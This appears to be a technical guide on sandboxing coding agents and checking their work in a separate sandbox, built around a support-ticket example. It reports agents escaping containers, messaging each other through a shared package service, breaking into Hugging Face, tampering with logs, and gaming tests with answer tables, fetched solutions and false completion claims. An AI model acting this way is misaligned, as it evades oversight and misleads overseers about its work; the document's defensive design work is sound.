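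Airlock doesn't try to prevent misuse of services that the policy allows, so it would carry out a harmful request that follows the rules. It also runs an agent's subagents in the same virtual machine as the agent. For ticket 4127, that setup would protect the supervisor from the coder but wouldn't by itself protect the replier from the coder. Protecting the replier would require a separate virtual machine for each associate, which would take more memory and start-up time.

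### Testing the sandbox before the agent starts

A sandbox can lack a limit without anyone noticing, because the agent's legitimate work continues. A developer might turn off a network rule to investigate a fault and forget to restore it, and the coder's tests would still pass.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) presents an open-source system for running agents that includes "sandbox integrity verification". Before the agent starts work, the system tries actions that the sandbox should block. If any of them succeeds, the system will not start. For the coder, these tests could include reading a file outside the branch, writing to a system folder and connecting to an outside server.

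Testing a sandbox gives better evidence of its limits than reading its configuration file, which shows only what the developer intended. But the test covers only the actions someone thought to include, at the time it is run. It can miss a limit that stops working later, or a way out through a service the coder is allowed to use.

Fokou also tested the part of the system that checks proposed actions. The tests bypassed the language model and sent 280 harmful requests straight to the checks, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. The default settings blocked all but three (98.9%), and the strictest settings blocked them all. These figures don't measure how often the start-up test catches a faulty sandbox.

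### How common are sandboxes?

Many agents run with no sandbox at all. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding agents as of July 2026 and found:

| Sandbox | Agents |
|---|---|
| Part of the product | Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenHands |
| Included, but the user has to turn it on | Claude Code |
| Depends on where the user chooses to run commands | Hermes, Mini-SWE-Agent |
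| None | Aider, Mistral Vibe, OpenClaw, OpenCode, Pi |

The study counts products rather than users, so it doesn't show what share of agents' work happens in a sandbox. The word "sandbox" can also be misleading, because OpenCode's source code uses it for a separate working copy of the program's files, which prevents conflicting edits but doesn't stop a command from reading the rest of the computer.

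Building a sandbox for several operating systems takes thousands of lines of code, but not every large codebase includes one. Hermes has about 642,000 lines and no operating-system isolation of its own. When commands run directly on the user's computer, Hermes relies on rules about dangerous commands. Its developers put more effort into detecting malicious instructions in the files it reads.

Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox because, they argue, a partial one inside the agent's own process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". That is a good reason not to advertise a weak sandbox, but it doesn't make running without one any safer. Users can add a sandbox or a micro-VM as an extension.

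Codex's sandbox keeps some folders read-only even inside a folder the agent may edit, including the one that stores the project's version history. Codex subagents inherit their parent's sandbox. Gemini CLI removes credentials from a command's environment by looking for names such as "TOKEN" and "SECRET". This is less dependable than OpenShell's fake keys, because the filter has to recognize every credential, whereas OpenShell never supplies the real ones.

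### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The tests measured how well models could find and exploit security flaws, so OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model.

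Each test ran in its own container, and the containers weren't supposed to have open access to the internet. But the agents sometimes needed software packages, so OpenAI let the containers get them from a shared internal service. Many of the containers used the same credential for that service.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents begin leaving one another messages on the package service, and some use it to reach the internet |
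| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff decide that the test can continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity makes the service unavailable, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents find another way to exchange messages through the service and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
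| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects its agents to the break-in |

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, also investigated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes, used the unapproved channel.

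The containers separated the agents' files and processes, but all the agents could write to the same service, so the assumption that they couldn't affect one another was wrong. A shared credential let them leave messages there in May without exploiting a flaw. They did exploit flaws in the service to reach the internet, which the service could access but their containers couldn't.

The containers didn't fully confine the agents either. On 9 July, two agents separately gained control of the virtual machines around their containers. One then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent reached the internet through the package service instead, because the controls made an exception for that service and the agents could take it over.

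Afterwards, OpenAI required a micro-VM for every workload in that research environment, at first blocked all outgoing connections, and removed the package service. The micro-VMs make it harder to escape from a container, but they wouldn't have stopped the messages, because agents in separate virtual machines can still write to a service they share. A start-up test that tried only direct connections would have passed even though the agents could communicate through the shared service.

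Jason Keirstead, the technology chief at LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the sandboxed agents' access to this kind of service was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI says some tasks did need packages. A compromise for ticket 4127 would be to install the libraries before the coder starts and then remove the connection, a step that Red Hat's published commands don't include. If the coder needs packages during the task, its credential should allow downloads only, and no other associate should share it.

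Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The June alert shows why detection alone isn't enough. Staff correctly linked the activity to the test and the package service but let the test continue. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders didn't yet understand the significance of the messages.

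OpenAI now wants several overlapping but independent controls for each security goal. Independence is hard to achieve because if two barriers both make an exception for the same package service, an agent that takes over that service can get past both.

The incident is weaker evidence of how often ordinary agents would try to escape, because the tests ran without the usual safeguards and some tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could make attempts to compromise infrastructure over 100 times less common. Even rare attempts matter when a company runs thousands of agents, and a sandbox has to contain the agent when the model's training fails to prevent an attempt.

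Like OpenAI, Anthropic had this problem. It said Claude models had breached three organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026.

Breaking out of the sandbox was only one of the ways the agents at OpenAI tried to get better test results. Greenblatt reports that within four hours they found a universal way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it, and some tried to tamper with the logs.

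## Why check the work in a second sandbox?

An associate doesn't have to escape from its sandbox to influence its own test results if the tests run inside that sandbox. The coder on ticket 4127 may edit branch fix-4127 and run programs, so it can also change the files and programs that decide whether its patch passes:

| What the coder can change | On purpose | By accident |
|---|---|---|
| The tests | deletes a test that fails | rewrites a test to match the program's wrong output |
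| The test tools | makes a failed run count as a pass | installs a library that the released program won't have |
| The report | claims a pass without running the tests | describes a run from before its last edit |

Agents often finish without checking the final version of their work. *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, gave agents a running application and asked them to build a copy. Depending on the model, agents restarted their program and looked at the result after their last code change in only 23.6% to 47.5% of runs, although they may have tested earlier versions. One agent reported that six of seven results matched the original but listed only five.

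A model's score can depend heavily on whether someone detects deliberate cheating. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR doesn't consider these figures robust, and its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

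Even when an agent isn't cheating, its statement that it has finished a task is weak evidence that it has solved it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review that includes case studies of Jarmak's own systems, describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

### Checking the coder's patch

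Suppose the coder reports in minute 40 that it has fixed the payment bug. The company could then follow a procedure that combines parts of several published designs:

1. Trusted software stops all the coder's processes. Otherwise, a program that the coder left running could change a file while the software copies it.
2. The software freezes the files and calculates their hash. Any later change to the files would produce a different hash.
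3. It creates a fresh checking sandbox and copies only the hashed files into it. Altered test tools, saved results and forgotten settings stay behind.
4. It adds the hidden tests and restores the original version of any test that the coder edited. The coder has never seen the hidden tests, so it can't write a patch that passes only those cases.
5. It runs the tests without network access, so the patch can't download an answer or send the hidden tests to anyone.
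6. A signing service outside the checking sandbox signs a receipt for that hash if the patch passes. The coder can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the signing key.
7. A separate release service checks the receipt and the hash, and merges the patch only if both are valid. This prevents the coder from releasing a different version from the one that passed.

Step 3 depends on what the hash covers. *PCM* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evidence-carrying messages between agents, explains why hashing the coder's working folder isn't enough. Version-control software can ignore some files in that folder, and an ignored settings file could change the test result without changing the hash. The paper proposes a safer method for a later draft. The agent would name a saved version of the code, and trusted software would copy that version into a fresh folder that the agent can't write to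 and run the tests there.

If the patch fails, the coder can try again, but its next attempt gets a new hash and a new check. Jarmak also recommends that nobody revise work that already has a verdict. Without this rule, a small correction made after a successful test could be released under the old receipt.

Restoring the original tests can also block a good patch. Suppose an old test passes only if the checkout charges customers for a failed payment, which is the bug the customer reported. The correct patch would fail that test. The coder can propose a new version of the test, but a person should approve it, because a coder with a wrong patch could make the same proposal.

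The release service should merge the frozen copy instead of fetching the branch again. It also has to confirm that the main version of the program hasn't changed since the check. If another developer changed the checkout's price rounding in minute 42, both patches could pass their own tests and still fail when merged. The company would then have to test the combined version.

### What the two sandboxes must not share

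The checking sandbox protects the verdict only if the coder has no other way to affect the check. The two sandboxes therefore shouldn't share any of these:

| Shared resource | What the coder could do |
|---|---|
| Writable storage | change the tests or the results |
| A package store that the coder can write to | supply an altered library to the checker |
| Credentials | read the hidden tests or start checks under the checker's name |
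| Running processes | interfere with the test program |
| The kernel | take over the checker after escaping from a container |

The package store is easy to overlook because it looks like a harmless convenience, but agents misused one in the Hugging Face incident.

The sandboxes should probably start from the same read-only system image, because a patch may behave differently with other library versions. The checker should load that image from a trusted source instead of copying the coder's installed software.

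The director shouldn't control the check either. An injected instruction could lead it to choose easier tests or approve the coder's work without testing it. The operator should choose the tests before the task starts and withhold the signing key and release permission from all agents, as separation of duties requires.

### What a signed receipt covers

*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) argues that "tested" and "done" are only claims until current evidence supports them. Its method uses a gate that lets work move to the next stage only if the evidence matches the current state of the code. The "proof" is evidence the gate accepts under stated assumptions about whom to trust. It doesn't establish that the program is correct.

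*Beyond the Agent Harness* (Hua, 2026) describes a similar mechanism in a system that runs coding agents for six projects, mostly in healthcare and elderly care. A host outside the agent's sandbox runs the checks and signs a receipt that identifies the repository, the task, the starting version, the files and the test environment. Each receipt expires within an hour. The paper is a case study by one person, who designed, operated and evaluated the system.

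Hua tested whether the system would refuse receipts that it shouldn't accept:

| What Hua changed | What exposes the change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The receipt, or the key that signed it | the signature | rejected |
| Nothing, but the receipt had expired | the expiry time | rejected |
| The task, starting version or environment | the matching field in the receipt | rejected |
| The code, after the check | the hash of the files | rejected |
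| Nothing | – | accepted |

In a test of the whole process, the system rejected a deliberately faulty change and accepted the repaired version. The rejection rules worked in the cases Hua tried, but Hua has no data on how many bad patches the system stopped in ordinary use, and no test had an agent try to reach the checking host.

The system also lacks the separation in step 7. The checks and the release run on the same virtual machine under the same user account, and the scheduling software holds an administrator's credential. An attacker with access to that machine or credential could bypass the checks.

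Hua sees another possible gap in the listed fields, which don't identify the set of tests or the version of the checking software. Suppose the company adds a stricter payment test ten minutes after the coder's patch passes. If the receipt doesn't identify the old tests, the release service might accept the receipt even though the patch hasn't passed the new one. Jarmak would tie each verdict to the version of the work, the version of the checker, and the environment where the check ran.

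*CATP* (2026) deals with the same issue in signed receipts for permission decisions. Its software copies the policy's hash from the record it made at the time of the decision, and never calculates it later from the current policy file, which someone may have changed. A test receipt could record the hash of the hidden tests in the same way.

A valid signature still can't show that the checking host reported a real result. An attacker who takes over that host can sign a pass without running any tests. *CATP* acknowledges this limit for its own receipts. A second checker would help, provided it doesn't depend on the same host or key.

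### Keeping answers and tests out of reach

Agents rewarded for passing tests have a strong incentive to find ways around them. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report in *Avalon-M1* that they saw this while training a model to direct up to eight specialists. They used 147 environments, each with its own tasks and scoring, and kept checking the agents' work for cheating and other faults. In total, they made 305 fixes to the code of 114 environments.

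The agents had administrator rights inside their sandbox and could change almost any file there, including the test tools. Zarov and colleagues therefore trust nothing inside it. They keep the correct answers on a server outside and add the hidden tests to the sandbox only when the agents submit their work. Before grading, the server compares the test tools and other protected files with a list it made before the agents started. It repeats the comparison after grading, before giving any credit.

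This design grades the work in the agents' own sandbox, so part of the comparison relies on tools that the agents could have replaced. Zarov and colleagues say that agents that replaced several tools together might hide the changes, although the researchers haven't seen this happen. The fresh sandbox in step 3 avoids the problem because the coder never had access to the tools in it.

Zarov and colleagues considered a separate grading sandbox but decided it was not a sufficient defense, because it limits what a submission can do during the test but not what the submission contains. In a task to write a compiler, one agent submitted a program with a table of known answers. It scored 1,247 points, compared with 289 for the best honest submission.

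The graders had tried to prevent this by renaming variables and changing the spacing in the test programs, but the table still matched all 518 programs. More thorough rewriting made the table miss 98.6% of the time. Zarov and colleagues consider newly generated test programs the complete solution. For ticket 4127, the checker could generate new payment amounts and card errors for every check instead of keeping one secret list.

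Hiding the tests also helps only if agents can't find the answer elsewhere. In some environments, the project's version history contained the correct solution. After the team removed it from the history of one set of tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the code from the public internet instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

### Freezing the work before the test

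The benchmark in *RECREATIONWORLD* has 250 applications on five platforms, including Windows and Android. When an agent submits its copy of an application, the system stops the agent's processes, freezes its files, and then runs hidden tests on the copy in a clean environment.

The researchers first ran every test on the original application and discarded those that failed or gave unstable results. People reviewed the rest before the researchers finalized the list. If the agent's program crashes or never reaches a test, that test counts as a failure, so the program can't raise its score by avoiding difficult tests. But a broken isolation check invalidates the whole run, because the score would no longer measure the agent's work.

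The researchers also counted attempts to use the outside network, open protected files, inspect the installed original or gain extra privileges. GLM-5.3 had the highest average in all four categories. GPT-6 Astra ranked second for network attempts but lowest for protected files. These counts include blocked and repeated attempts and don't show what the agents intended, but they support the researchers' conclusion that prompt instructions aren't enough to keep agents away from test material.

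Isolation was weaker on some platforms. On Android, an agent could in principle recover the original application from the device, and the researchers hadn't verified that all network traffic was blocked. Websites have to send their code to the browser, so the researchers hid only the tests and expected results, and searched the submissions for direct copies. In one case, an agent altered the copied material enough to escape detection.

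### The patch as hostile input

The checker has to run the patch to test it, so the coder's code runs next to the hidden tests and could try to read them, change the results or attack the sandbox. Zarov and colleagues found a test program that accepted a results file the agent could have written itself. They also decided against grading work on the server that holds the answers, because the agent's code would run beside them.

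The company can reduce these risks by running part of the check outside the sandbox. A program there could send in a test payment, collect the patch's output and compare it with the expected result. The patch would have access to the input, but not to the expected result or the signing key. Deleting the sandbox after each check would stop one patch from leaving anything behind for the next.

This arrangement works best when a test has a clear input and output. A test that checks the program's internal functions usually has to run in the same process as the program, where the patch can interfere with it more easily. Hua's sources don't describe how the checking host keeps an agent's code away from the signing key, so it's unclear how well that system handles such a patch.

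The checker's isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. In one environment that Zarov and colleagues examined, the protection around submitted programs had never worked, and the grader had silently run them with full permissions. The start-up tests for an execution sandbox are therefore useful for a checking sandbox too.

Developers also have to decide what happens when the check crashes. For the coder's patch, the safe rule is to issue no receipt, so a patch can't get through by breaking the checker. In training, however, ending a run without a grade could let an agent avoid a bad score. If a protection layer fails, Zarov and colleagues therefore record the failure and continue grading, because their other checks don't depend on that layer.

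### Feedback without the answers

The coder needs feedback on why its patch failed, but that feedback can reveal the hidden tests. Zarov and colleagues found that 60 environments returned some part of the correct answers, the scoring guide or the tests to the model. One returned a list of the hidden tests and their results after every failed submission. The team changed the feedback to show only whether the work was correct, the score and the counts.

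The coder can learn about the hidden tests even if it sees only how many passed. With 14 tests, that count has 15 possible values, so each attempt can reveal up to log₂ 15, or about 3.9, bits, compared with at most 1 bit for a single pass-or-fail result. With unlimited attempts, the coder could change one thing at a time and learn which changes raise the count.

For ticket 4127, the company could give the coder ordinary tests with full error messages and use the hidden tests only to decide on release. If the patch fails the hidden tests three times, the engineer could read the detailed results and explain the missing requirement without revealing the exact test. This takes some of the engineer's time, but only for patches that already passed the ordinary tests.

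### When the environments differ

A patch can pass in one sandbox and fail in another without any dishonesty. In Hua's case study, the same set of tests gave these results:

| Where the tests ran | Failures | Errors | Skipped tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted sandbox | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| External sandbox | 7 | 12 | 4 |
| Baseline run | 7 | 12 | 4 |

Hua concludes that the records don't establish the cause, although the restricted sandbox is a natural explanation. They contain only totals, so the same numbers could come from different failed tests. They also don't show whether the code or settings changed between the runs, or where the baseline run took place.

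Testing the original program and the patched one in the same checking sandbox can make such a difference easier for the company to explain. If a test fails on both, the patch probably didn't cause the failure. The checker should record the result of every test and not count a skipped test as a pass. Otherwise, a missing payment simulator could cause the checker to skip all the relevant tests and approve the patch.

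### When the tests are wrong

A well-isolated checker can still apply a bad test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers have used to compare coding agents. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed to solve. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models did poorly on them, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole set. But even if all the other problems had perfect tests, 82 of the 500, or 16.4%, would have flawed ones. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A private checking sandbox doesn't help with this, because the model was trained on the material before it started work.

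Faulty work can also pass its tests. In Hua's case study, a medical form with a known defect passed all ten of its old tests but failed two of twelve new ones. For another defect, two systems each produced a repair that passed all 73 hidden checks, but one of the repaired pages still asked the user for clarification after they had answered, a situation none of the checks covered.

Developers can test the checker before they rely on it. They can give it several correct patches, which it should accept, and the unrepaired program, which it should reject. Hua did this after a mistake in the grading program caused wrong verdicts. The corrected grading program accepted all five known-correct patches and rejected every unrepaired version.

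It also helps to submit worthless work to the checker. In one training environment that Zarov and colleagues describe, a program that always printed "error" earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. The checker for ticket 4127 should reject a patch that refuses every payment, even though such a patch would never charge anyone twice.

### Tests, replay, models and people

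Tests suit the coder's patch because the company can describe what a correct payment looks like. Other work may need a different checker:

| Checker | What it does | Where it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | run the work and compare the results | code with clear requirements | they miss what nobody thought to test |
| Replay | recalculates an answer from recorded data | totals, comparisons and lists | it can't tell whether the data is true |
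| Model reviewer | judges the work against written criteria | wording and appearance | it can misjudge the work or follow instructions hidden in it |
| Human reviewer | reads or tries the work | unclear requirements and serious consequences | people are slow and can miss details |

*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) describes a form of replay. Suppose the director asks an associate to calculate how much the customer paid in duplicate charges. Trusted software records the payment data the associate received and keeps a hash of it. The associate submits an amount, the records it used and the calculation, such as a sum. The checker confirms that those records match the recorded data and repeats the calculation, using only operations from a fixed list.

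The associate can't change the requirements during the task. If it leaves out a required value or adds the numbers incorrectly, the check fails. The check tests whether the recorded data supports the answer, but not whether that data is accurate. If the payment service returned the wrong charges, the checker will confirm the wrong total.

A model reviewer can judge things that are hard to express in code. In *RECREATIONWORLD*, a Qwen3.7-Plus model compared screenshots with written statements about what they should show and answered yes or no. One Android application passed all its visual checks but only 55.1% of its programmatic tests. Many of the functions behind its screens didn't work, so the visual score alone would have been misleading.

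Agreement between reviewers can also give false confidence. In an example from Jarmak, two graders judge 100 pieces of work. Both accept 85, both reject 5, and they disagree on the other 10. They agree 90% of the time, but because each accepts 90 pieces, they would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance, gives a much less impressive result:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
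      = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82)
      ≈ 0.44
```

Two model reviewers that accept everything would agree every time without detecting any mistakes. Developers therefore need examples with known faults to find out whether a reviewer is useful. A second model may also make the same mistakes as the first, especially if both come from the same developer.

People can notice that a patch solves the wrong problem, which a test based on the same misunderstanding won't reveal. But people miss problems too, as the volunteers did in the study by Hossain and colleagues. A reviewer's decision also has to affect the release. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work goes ahead, from a gate that stops the work.

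Hidden tests could be the basic pass-or-fail check on the coder's patch, with a model reviewer looking for problems they don't cover. The reviewer could stop the release or send the patch to the engineer, but it couldn't approve a patch that failed the tests. The engineer would review changes to sensitive files, such as those that handle card payments, because a missed fault there could do the most harm.

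### Actions that take effect at once

A patch can wait in a checking sandbox because it doesn't affect customers until the company releases it. Some actions take effect immediately, such as an associate reading another customer's record. Testing the associate's report later can't undo that disclosure, so the policy engine has to refuse the request before the data leaves the database.

The replier can draft a message to the customer, and a checker can examine its exact text and recipient. The mail service should then send that draft, not a new version from the replier. The checker can confirm that the message contains no private code and describes the repair correctly, but can't predict how the customer will understand it or who else will read it.

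Payments are similarly hard to test. Testing with a simulated payment service can confirm that the program requests a $50 refund for the right customer, but not that the real service will accept the request or respond before the connection fails. The company can limit its loss by sending one small refund and confirming it before sending the rest, although that first refund still takes effect without a complete test.

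If the associate's sandbox crashes after it sends a refund request, a retry could pay the customer twice. Jarmak describes preventing this by having the software save the planned action and a unique identifier before it contacts the outside service. A replacement associate can then retry with the same identifier, and the service can return the earlier result instead of paying again. If the service doesn't recognize such identifiers, someone has to check the customer's account before anyone retries the refund.
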